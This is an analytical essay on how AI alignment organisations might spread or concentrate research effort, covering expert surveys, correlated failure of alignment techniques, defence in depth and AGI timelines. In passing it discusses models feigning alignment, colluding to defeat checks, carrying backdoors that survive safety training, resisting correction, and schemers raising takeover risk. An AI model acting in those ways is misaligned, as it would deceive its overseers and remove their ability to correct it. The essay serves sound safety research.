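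Language models have some skill at recognising better research directions in advance. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that in earlier work they picked the better of two options more often than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) finds that models with only 8 billion parameters can outperform leading models at the task after training on examples. Models can therefore learn to forecast from past results, at least when there are many of them.

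Predictions are less accurate outside machine learning. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences with 14 to 26 per cent accuracy, and human experts managed about 20 per cent. The models were no more accurate when they were more confident. That is a serious weakness for anyone making a large bet, because the size of a bet should depend on how reliable the forecast behind it is.

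Other tests measure how well a model's judgement matches that of researchers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citations, and its judgements carried over to later years and to fields it had not seen. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by language models with what research communities chose to study. The models were better at finding the directions a community works on than at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts rated the models' proposals furthest behind the human ones on expected success. Neither test can show whether a popular direction deserves its popularity, which someone would need to know before making a concentrated bet against the field.

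None of these tests measures the ability to predict which of several whole research directions will be most valuable. A benchmark result arrives within days or months and has an agreed score. Choosing between debate and control requires predicting the results of many experiments, some on systems nobody has built yet, and whether AI companies will use the method. Skill at predicting benchmark results could still help an organisation decide which experiments to run within a direction, and small trials can improve its estimates before it commits to one.

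### Expert ratings of alignment directions

The most systematic advance estimates for AI safety come from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers to rate some of 105 research areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents gave 546 assessments, about five per area, mostly in fields they knew.

For each area they assessed, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of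 25, and reported results for the 76 areas with at least three ratings for each statement.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 |
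| Feature and circuit analysis (a kind of interpretability) | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |
| Optimisation and loss landscapes (a branch of machine-learning theory) | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 76 |

These scores are not very skewed. The highest is about 4.6 times the lowest, and the top eight areas hold 15 per cent of the total, compared with 10.5 per cent if all the scores were equal. A scale from 1 to 5 can't capture a heavy tail, so this is not evidence against one in alignment.

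Suppose the raters knew every area's true value and gave a 5 to the best fifth, a 4 to the next fifth, and so on. The top tenth of areas would then receive 17 per cent of the points, whatever the true distribution, but with σ = 1.5 they would hold 59 per cent of the value. A rater who strongly agrees that one area would significantly reduce risk cannot give a higher rating to another that would reduce it a hundred times as much. To measure skew, a survey would have to ask for quantities, such as how many areas as valuable as debate would together be worth as much as control.

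The ranking is also imprecise. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth place. Four of the top five areas had only three or four ratings per question, as did all of the bottom three. With few raters, chance produces more extreme averages, so the optimizer's curse probably affects both ends of the list.

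Respondents agreed much more about some areas than others. The variance of their ratings, averaged over the two questions, was 0.29 for work on detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities, which sixteen people rated. It was 2.80 for building verifiable and robust AI architectures, which twelve people rated, and 2.56 for feature and circuit analysis. If people chose numbers from 1 to 5 at random, the expected variance would be 2. Respondents disagreed more than that about the last two areas because some rated them very high and others very low.

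An area can still be a good bet despite this kind of disagreement. If raters are split because a direction could turn out either exceptional or worthless, its expected value could be higher than that of a direction everyone rates at 4. The survey doesn't show whether raters disagreed for this reason or because they were confused. Its definition of tractability also lowers the scores of long, expensive projects. Methods for eliciting what a model knows but does not report scored 4.25 for importance and only 3.25 for tractability, which could mean that they are poor investments or that they need more than two years and $10 million.

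Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues took this as evidence of many good opportunities. It could also reflect respondents' optimism about their own fields, which nobody can check because the responses were anonymous. Above all, the survey can measure how much respondents agree but not how well they predict, because no one yet knows how valuable any of these areas will prove to be.

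### Conviction and convergence

A founder who wants to bet an organisation on one direction may reasonably reply that surveys and panels miss what the founder knows. Someone who has spent years on a method has seen failed experiments that were never published, and has a sense of which obstacles are temporary. Much of this is hard to put into a proposal. The founder also knows their own abilities and how long they are prepared to continue, which affect how much they will get from the direction.

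But knowing one direction well is not enough to show that it is the best of 20, because the founder usually knows the other 19 no better than an outside reviewer does. Their detailed knowledge is more useful for deciding whether and how to continue the direction than for comparing it with directions they have never tried.

Founders are also selected for optimism. Suppose 20 people independently estimate the value of the same direction, and their errors in the natural logarithm of that value have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the most optimistic person overestimates the logarithm by 1.87, and so the value by a factor of about 6.5. That person is the most likely to start an organisation to pursue the direction. Funders therefore mostly meet people with strong conviction, even if nobody has reasoned badly, and should discount that conviction accordingly.

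Researchers' predictions about their own papers are partial evidence of how well conviction predicts success. Authors who submitted to NeurIPS in 2021 gave their papers a median acceptance probability of about 70 per cent, but only about 26 per cent were accepted. Among authors with one accepted and one rejected paper, about a third had ranked the rejected paper higher, partly because the committees made errors. Co-authors also disagreed with each other about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time. Authors' rankings were therefore somewhat informative, but their confidence was far too high. If founders are similar, a funder should give their conviction some weight when ranking directions, but shouldn't use their stated odds of success to decide how much money to commit.

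A stronger form of the argument relies on several people reaching the same conclusion. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has said that people's views tend to converge the longer they work in the field. He gave the example of himself, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, who started from very different places and ended up working on essentially the same problem, which he described as what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. Some people infer that researchers who converge because each finds the same approach most promising should continue with it rather than spread out just for variety.

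If their judgements were independent, this would be good evidence. Three people making unrelated mistakes are unlikely to make the same one. But researchers in a small field read the same work, discuss it with one another and often depend on the same funders, so their errors may be correlated. If the correlation between errors is ρ, then the average of k equally reliable opinions is as accurate as that of

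k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three opinions are worth 1.5, and no number of opinions is worth more than 2. Wentworth's claim about different starting points is relevant because it would suggest a low ρ. However, he named people who had converged, and those who stayed in the field and disagreed, or left it, don't appear in the example.

Evaluators can also agree because they share a poor criterion. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers by their number of references. The three researchers also converged on a problem, but not on a method for solving it. An organisation might be persuaded that understanding abstraction matters and still have little idea which research direction would achieve it.

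In most fields, people with strong convictions can eventually find out how good their judgement is. Venture investors see which companies succeed, and the NIH sees which grants lead to cited papers or new treatments. Alignment researchers can check predictions about intermediate results, such as whether a method will detect sabotage in a test. But no alignment direction has yet prevented a catastrophe, so nobody has a record of picking directions that do, and nobody can calculate r.

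An organisation still has to assume some value for r. The rough NIH correction gives 0.35 for panels that judge well-defined projects within established fields. Alignment directions are broader, their results are further away, and the choice is usually among directions that have already survived some criticism, so a figure between 0.1 and 0.3 seems more plausible. With γ = 0.5, that range supports giving the top-rated direction roughly two to four times an equal share of effort. A founder who wants to concentrate effort much more than that needs reason to think either that their foresight is far better or that returns to effort diminish much more slowly.

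## When alignment directions fail together

An organisation that puts everything into one direction leaves the rest to other groups. That is reasonable if the others could still succeed if its own direction failed. But directions with different names and methods can depend on the same claim about AI systems, and if that claim is false, they all fail.

Suppose ten organisations each back a different direction with a 10 per cent chance of success, and the field needs only one of them to work. If the directions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption, which has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and that if it is true, each direction independently has a 50 per cent chance of success. Each direction still has a 10 per cent chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one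 works falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 20 per cent.

The ten directions could also form several families, each with its own assumption. At least one direction in a family of n works with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), and the families succeed or fail independently.

| How the ten directions divide | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Ten independent directions | 65% |
| Five families of two | 56% |
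| Two families of five | 35% |
| One family of ten | 20% |

Every row has an average of one success. With a single family, however, there are no successes four times out of five and about five the rest of the time, when one would have been enough. The loss comes from this duplication. If the value of each success simply added to the total, correlation would leave the average unchanged. If a job needed two directions to work together, a shared assumption would help, because both would succeed 5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if they were independent.

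When the field needs only one success, each organisation's best choice depends on what the others have chosen. If the ten directions are independent, every organisation can concentrate on one and the field is still diversified. If they all belong to a single family, the field has effectively made a single bet, and the tenth organisation adds only 0.02 percentage points to the field's chance of success. Moving that organisation to an unrelated direction with the same 10 per cent chance would raise the field's chance from 20 to 28 per cent. The move would be worthwhile even if the unrelated direction had only a 1 in 4,000 chance of success.

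### Spreading effort inside one organisation

Shared assumptions also limit what an organisation gains by spreading its own effort. Suppose it has one direction with a 10 per cent chance of success and could add more without weakening the first. Adding a second direction from the same family would raise its chance of at least one success to 15 per cent, and adding more from that family could never raise it above 20 per cent. Adding one direction from outside the family instead would raise it to 19 per cent.

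Dividing a fixed staff weakens each direction. Under diminishing returns with γ = 0.5, a direction on a quarter of the effort keeps half its value. If that means half its chance of working when its assumption is true, an organisation that divides its effort equally over four directions has a 14 per cent chance of at least one success if they are all in one family, and a 19 per cent chance if they are in four independent families. The more reliably a direction works once its assumption is true, the less an organisation gains by adding others that share it.

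### When the shared unknown is how hard alignment is

Few assumptions decide success completely. More often, some unknown fact makes many directions easier or harder together. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* repeats an analogy from the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, that nobody really knows how hard alignment is, so we could be living in "Adversaria" or "Basinland".

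Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, and each of ten directions has a 19 per cent chance of working in the easier world and a 1 per cent chance in the harder one. Each direction's average chance of working is again 10 per cent. The chance that at least one works is 88 per cent in the easier world and 10 per cent in the harder one, or 49 per cent overall.

If nine such directions already exist, a tenth of the same kind adds 1.9 percentage points. A direction with a 10 per cent chance in the harder world and none in the easier one adds 4.6 points, although its overall chance of working is only 5 per cent. It adds more because it can succeed in the harder world, where the others probably fail. A funder who ranked directions by their individual chances would choose the one that adds less.

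### Defence in depth

The same arithmetic applies when a company uses several safety measures on one system. This approach is called defence in depth, and its purpose is that one measure can hold when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast it with seeking a single technique that could guarantee safety. They doubt that any one technique could be reliable enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it for preventing misuse.

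In their example, ten techniques each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. The probability of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

Even a small shared risk removes most of the benefit. Suppose that one percentage point of each technique's 10 per cent chance of failure comes from a cause that defeats all ten, and that the rest is independent. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1 per cent, a hundred million times higher than if the techniques were fully independent. Two techniques already bring the chance down to 1.8 per cent, so adding the other eight lowers it by less than one percentage point. People can therefore count on the large reductions they associate with defence in depth only if they can rule out a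 common cause more precisely than anyone in alignment can.

A plan on the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic shows how layers can depend on one another. Developers would test a model for signs of misalignment, quickly look for the cause of any they found, rewind the fine-tuning and try again until the model appeared well aligned. They would keep monitoring it after release. Suppose half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, and a test catches 90 per cent of these without ever rejecting a good one. About 9 per cent of the models that pass are then misaligned. A second test with independent blind spots lowers this to about 1 per cent, but one with the same blind spots leaves it at 9 per cent, however often the developers repeat the cycle.

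### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai made the most direct attempt to find out which alignment techniques fail together. They chose seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training steers it towards the kind they rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another AI model supplies some or all of the ratings, following principles that people have written down.
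- Weak-to-strong generalisation: developers train a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions, but has no goals and takes no actions in the world.
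- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, developers train a new system to reproduce the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

For each technique, they considered seven failure modes, which they define as conditions with a non-negligible chance of making a technique fail:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay what safety costs in money or performance, which Dung and Mai call the safety tax.
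- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
- Collusion: AI systems work together to defeat measures in which one checks another.
- Emergent misalignment: narrow training on something bad, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
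- Generalisation: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table, ✗ means the technique is prone to the failure mode, – means it isn't, and ? means Dung and Mai found the case unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
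| RLAIF | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six failure modes. RLHF has all of them except collusion, which it avoids because its feedback comes from people. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the way all three techniques train a model, first on a large body of text and then with examples and feedback. The techniques are also cheap, which makes companies more likely to use them. Weak-to-strong generalisation has an estimated 2 to 20 full-time staff (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, 2025), far fewer than iterative alignment, the broad category that includes RLHF.

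Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai expect debate to stop working at some level of AI capability because a person has to judge it, and they compare this to gorillas judging a debate between humans. They think representation engineering could work at any level of capability because it acts on whatever internal activity drives a behaviour. But developers apply it after a model has learned its abilities, so a model that had already become deceptive might trick them.

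### How far to trust the table

Two people judged each entry in the table by reading the literature and reasoning about the case, without doing experiments. They call the analysis highly exploratory. They also left out monitoring, evaluations and control, which limit the damage from a model that is already misaligned. These measures may well fail in different circumstances from the seven techniques, so failures across the field as a whole could be less correlated than the table suggests.

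Some of the judgements are open to dispute. Dung and Mai treat debate as safe from deception because formal results show that honest strategies win, but those results assume idealised conditions, and whether debate works in practice is still unknown. Deception and collusion are also hard to separate in debate, since two deceptive debaters could cooperate to hide what the debate is meant to expose. Critics of interpretability argue that a deployed model with access to outside notes may represent information differently, which would break tools developed on the original model.

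The paper's text also conflicts with its table. The text describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. The text calls capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark for that entry. The concluding discussion omits representation engineering's problem with generalisation, although both the table and the earlier text include it.

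To see how much these differences matter, suppose each of the seven conditions has an independent 20 per cent chance of arising, and that a technique fails if any condition it is prone to arises. (Dung and Mai claim only that such a technique might fail, and they give no probabilities.) If we count unclear cases as failures, the chance that at least one technique works is as follows.

| Techniques in use | Chance that at least one works |
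|---|---|
| RLHF | 33% |
| RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong | 33% |
| Representation engineering | 64% |
| Representation engineering and RLHF | 64% |
| Representation engineering and debate | 69% |
| Representation engineering and iterated amplification | 77% |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | 82% |

Adding RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation to RLHF achieves nothing in this model, because everything that defeats RLHF also defeats them. Adding iterated amplification to representation engineering gains 13 points according to the table but none according to the text, where everything that defeats representation engineering also defeats iterated amplification. An organisation would need to resolve this discrepancy before deciding whether to fund iterated amplification as a hedge.

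Dung and Mai recommend more work on Scientist AI, perhaps by publicly funded projects that face less commercial pressure. They also recommend more work on combining debate with representation engineering, which they say prevents almost all the failure modes. In the calculation above, however, debate adds only 5 points to representation engineering, because both still fail if generalisation fails and debate has many failure modes of its own.

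They also recommend research on generalisation itself, because poor generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques. Halving the chance of that condition, from 20 to 10 per cent, would raise the pair's chance of success from 69 to 78 per cent. Work on a common cause of failure can therefore be worth more than another technique, and an organisation could reasonably concentrate on it.

Techniques that fail in different circumstances may be hard to use together. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering all fit the usual way of training models. Debate and iterated amplification are designed for systems that learn their abilities and their alignment in one process, and Scientist AI needs a new kind of system. If developers can't combine such techniques in one model, they can still keep one in reserve in case the usual methods fail,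 but they lose the benefit of using both at once.

### Spreading work across assumptions

In 2017, Krakovna argued for covering the range of reasonable assumptions and named several on which researchers differed. The most important was how closely future AI systems will resemble present ones. Researchers who expect a close resemblance run experiments on current systems, while those who don't are more inclined to derive safety properties from first principles. Her impression was that industry researchers assumed more similarity than researchers at MIRI did.

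Her other dimensions were whether researchers specify what they want a system to do or have it learn this from data, what level of abstraction they work at, and whether they study one unified system or many separate parts that check one another. She thought the modular approach was neglected. She also noted that overlapping approaches can provide useful redundancy. For example, a general instruction to avoid harm and a specific one to keep the air breathable would both discourage a system from polluting.

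Krakovna's list starts from what researchers believe, whereas Dung and Mai start from what could go wrong. The two approaches can give different answers about whether two directions would fail together. RLHF and debate with human judges are different methods, but both fail if people can't evaluate the work of very capable systems. Two groups can also share an assumption about future systems but little else. A funder who wants independent bets has to examine the assumptions that would make each direction fail if they were false, which may not be the ones that distinguish it from other directions.

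How much effort should go into directions that rely on an unlikely assumption depends on how many good attempts already rely on the likely one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that future systems will resemble current ones and a 20 per cent chance that they won't, and that each direction can work only in the case it is designed for. Suppose also that the field has ten teams and the goal is at least one success.

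If each direction has an even chance of working when its assumption holds, the best split is six teams on the likelier assumption and four on the other. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the best split is eight and two, and at 10 per cent all ten teams should work on the likelier assumption. Splitting teams across assumptions is therefore most valuable when the individual directions are good, because with weak directions another team on the likelier assumption raises the overall chance of success more than a first team on the other.

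### Which problems the agendas address

Another way to look for gaps is to count how many agendas address each problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) does this for 13 problems, adapted from a list by the researcher known as davidad.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over correctly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system can fool human supervisors | 26 |
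| Human values are complex and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Systems with very different goals may seek the same things, such as power | 8 |
| A confined system might escape | 8 |
| Systems have reasons to resist correction or shutdown | 6 |
| Preventing a catastrophe fairly, without concentrating power | 4 |
| Humanlike minds may not be safe | 3 |
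| People may be unable to negotiate with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous AI abilities | 1 |
| Doing so may require plans too complex for people to understand | 0 |

The first three problems account for 79 of the 128 entries, though one agenda can count towards several problems. The most popular problem is also the failure mode that Dung and Mai found in six of the seven techniques they examined, so researchers appear to be working on the most widely shared weakness.

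According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the counts are the reviewers' best guesses about which problems each of some 70 agendas would affect if it succeeded. The review covered about a year of public technical work up to the end of November 2025 and mostly left out policy. Leaving out policy probably explains the low count for someone else deploying an unsafe system, since policy is the obvious way to prevent that. The reviewers also admit that they mainly captured problems people can already write papers about. The last two problems may therefore be less neglected than they appear, and some may not be real problems.

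A high count of agendas shows that a problem is popular, but the agendas may not be independent attempts to solve it. If 29 agendas shared one assumption about how models learn, they would be closer to one attempt than to 29.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) describes steering, which changes a model's internal activity or output probabilities without changing its weights. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) describes a training method in which developers ask a model for mild misbehaviour so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. The two methods work at different stages, but they might fail together because the review lists exactly the same assumptions for both. These include that progress will be smooth, that models find it hard to deceive on the first attempt, that they learn roughly human concepts, and that no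 part of them develops goals of its own.

If ten such assumptions each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, there would be only a 35 per cent chance that all ten were true. The identical wording may just mean that the reviewers applied one description to a group of related agendas. Either method might also survive the failure of some assumptions. Still, unlike the counts by problem, the list makes it possible to ask which assumptions are essential to each method.

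### Why directions come to share weaknesses

Researchers often use the same AI models to check, label and judge the work of other models, so an error those models share can affect many research directions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

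Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developer and architecture. Using a model from another company therefore provides some independence, but less than it appears.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even when accuracy was held constant. In weak-to-strong training, the student improved more when it differed more from its supervisor, which is direct evidence that a safety technique can depend on how correlated the models are. But both papers date from the first half of 2025, and neither tests the models that companies now release. Agreement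 on exam questions is also only indirect evidence about whether models would miss the same act of sabotage.

AI systems trained from the same base can share a weakness before anyone applies a safety technique. *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* models a company that deploys many such systems. With probability p, the base training produces schemers, meaning systems that secretly work against their developers. Each system then independently differs from the base with probability ε. If x is the share of systems that scheme, the chance of a takeover is c·x^η, where c is the chance if they all scheme.

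Suppose p is 0.2 and c is 0.5. If all the systems are identical, the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent. If they vary, with ε = 0.2, the chance falls to 8 per cent when η = 2, so that danger grows with the square of the share, but rises to 16 per cent when η = 1. Variety makes it less likely that nearly all the systems scheme, but more likely that some do. Making failures independent therefore helps only if the remaining systems can contain the ones that fail.

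A change in how developers build AI could also make several directions fail at once. Arb Research's survey includes an agenda motivated by the worry that probes and steering will not transfer if later AI runs on a very different kind of hardware or computation. Experiments on today's models can't reveal this weakness, even if many research groups repeat them.

Funders can add to the correlation by judging projects by the same standards. Some critics of philanthropic funding argue that a varied list of projects may still reflect one worldview, because funders find unfamiliar approaches hard to assess. Krakovna suggested that grantmakers could filter proposals for quality and then choose among them by lottery. A lottery would stop one person's taste from deciding every grant, although a narrow filter would still produce a narrow portfolio. Funders would lose little by choosing at random if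 they are poor at ranking the proposals that pass the filter. The shallow review did not collect funding figures, so it can't show how much of the field depends on the same funders.

Deadlines are another reason directions fail together. Suppose three theoretical directions each need 15 years, and there is an even chance that dangerously capable AI arrives sooner. Half the time, all three fail for that reason alone, however different their ideas are. Adding a fourth 15-year direction doesn't reduce this risk, but adding a five-year direction could. Researchers who expect a short deadline and move to methods they can test quickly share a different risk, because their methods all depend on future systems resembling current ones.

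### How to measure shared failure

The most useful data would come from applying several techniques to the same models in the same situations and recording every result. Overall success rates are not enough, because if two monitors each miss 10 per cent of sabotage attempts, the share missed by both could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent.

Goel and colleagues start from a measure called error consistency,

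k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two monitors agree if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time. If they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, k is 0.5 and they both miss 5.5 per cent of the attempts. The second monitor has then reduced the share of missed attempts from 10 to 5.5 per cent, when an independent one would have reduced it to 1 per cent.

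The expected figure has to account for tasks that are hard for every technique. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem with exam questions, where most models tend to choose some of the same wrong answers. For each pair of models, it estimates the expected agreement from all the other models. It also has each model answer every question five times and compares all 25 pairs of answers, so that one unlucky answer has less influence. Researchers could compare safety techniques in the same way. If two techniques share more failures than the difficulty of the tasks would predict, they probably share a more specific weakness.

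Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only after a specific trigger. RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training could together fail to remove it. This shows that alignment methods can fail together, but measuring how often they do would require testing many different backdoors and other hidden faults.

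Rare joint failures would also take a very large number of tests to measure. If two techniques each fail 1 per cent of the time and are independent, they fail together on average once in 10,000 tests. A thousand tests with no joint failure would rule out only joint failure rates above about 0.3 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence), which is 30 times the independent rate. Running more tests on current models would not help measure failures that appear only in much more capable ones.

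For that kind of failure, the best substitute is to ask people for conditional forecasts. A survey could ask how likely control is to succeed if debate succeeds and if debate fails. In the first example, with one family of ten, learning that one direction had succeeded would raise the chance of another from 10 to 50 per cent, while learning that it had failed would lower it only to 5.6 per cent. Respondents who gave 10 per cent in both cases would be treating the directions as independent. Those who gave different answers should also name the assumption behind the difference, so that an organisation can check how many other groups depend on it before making the same bet.

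## What it costs to be wrong, and how staged commitment lowers it

The evidence suggests that it is hard to predict which alignment directions will succeed, so an organisation that backs only one will often back the wrong one. A low chance of success can be acceptable if a mistake loses only the organisation's own money, but it may be far too low if the mistake also makes a catastrophe more likely.

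### The costs and who bears them

| Cost of a failed bet | Who bears it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort denied to other directions | Everyone those directions would have protected | Other groups already working on them |
| Time lost before a deadline | Everyone, if the deadline is dangerously capable AI | Stopping early |
| Skills that don't transfer | The researchers and their employer | Using methods that other directions also need |
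| False assurance | Anyone harmed by a system that developers wrongly thought safe | Independent checks before release |
| Faster AI capabilities | Everyone | Measuring a method's effect on general ability |

When a research direction fails, the loss is whatever the same people would have achieved elsewhere. That can be very little if the best alternative already has plenty of staff. Lost time is harder to make up, because an organisation that discovers its mistake after three years can hire more people, but they can't recover three years of work that has to be done in sequence.

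Transferable skills matter partly because they make an organisation more likely to drop a research direction that isn't working. A researcher who has run debate experiments on language models can move to AI control fairly easily, since much of the engineering is the same. Someone who has spent years on a mathematical theory that nobody else uses may have to start again, which gives them a personal reason to see promise in the theory.

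False assurance can do the most damage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between failing to find an alignment method and wrongly believing that one has worked. Developers who know they lack a method can hold back the next system, while those who wrongly believe they have one may confidently release a misaligned system. Most sciences eventually correct such errors through later experiments, but in alignment the event that exposes the error could be a catastrophe.

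Suppose a method has a 10 per cent chance of working, and the final assessment passes every method that works and one in ten of those that don't. The method then has a 19 per cent chance of passing, and 9 of those 19 points are false assurance. If the company would have waited without the method, the bet has created a 9 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system. If the company would have released the system anyway, the false result makes little difference.

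A failed safety direction can also leave AI more capable. In image recognition, Hendrycks and Woodside note, models that classify images more accurately also tend to be better at detecting unusual inputs. A researcher can therefore report progress on detection, a safety property, just by making the model better in general. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend measuring both safety and general capability, and counting a method as safety progress only if it improves safety by more than the capability gain alone would predict.

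### Why a venture investor can afford more failures

An investor who puts a million dollars into a start-up can lose no more than that, and also makes many such bets. Suppose each bet has a 10 per cent chance of returning twenty times the stake and otherwise returns nothing. Thirty independent bets then have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one success, and the average return is twice the amount invested.

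An alignment organisation may get only one attempt, but that alone doesn't make a bet worse for someone who wants the largest expected reduction in risk, because variance doesn't change the expected value. The possibility of losing more than the stake does lower it. Suppose a direction has a 10 per cent chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an average reduction of 1 point. If one failure in five produces false assurance that raises the risk by 8 points, the average increase is 0.9 × 0.2 × 8 = 1.44 points, so the bet raises the risk overall. Someone who assumed, like an investor, that a failure can lose only the stake would have accepted it.

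Repeated bets also let an investor learn from mistakes. Alignment researchers can learn from a failed experiment, but not from a released system that causes irreversible harm.

Most failed research directions are abandoned before a developer relies on them. If an interpretability method doesn't work in the laboratory, the loss is mainly salaries, computing and time. Much larger losses become possible once a developer uses the method to decide what to release. It is therefore safer to concentrate on a few bets when choosing what to research than when choosing the safeguards for a powerful system. The people who bet on a method also shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether it is ready, because they would get much of the credit for success but bear only a small part of a shared loss.

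### A three-year bet under short and long timelines

A three-year bet that starts at the end of 2026 finishes at the end of 2029. Forecasters disagree about whether that is too late.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Their forecast draws on an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of this acceleration, but would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn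 that their modelling may contain errors. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts surveyed in April and May gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave a median probability of 80 per cent.

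Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that it exists. An AI system could replace researchers at an AI company well before it met that standard.

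Suppose each three-year bet independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, and an organisation can start another as soon as one fails.

| Useful time runs out at the end of | Complete three-year bets | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0% |
| 2029 | 1 | 10% |
| 2039 | 4 | 34% |
| 2050 | 8 | 57% |

A failed bet uses up an eighth of the organisation's time if it has until 2050, and all of it if it has until 2029. If time runs out in 2027, even choosing the right direction doesn't help unless the work is useful before it is complete.

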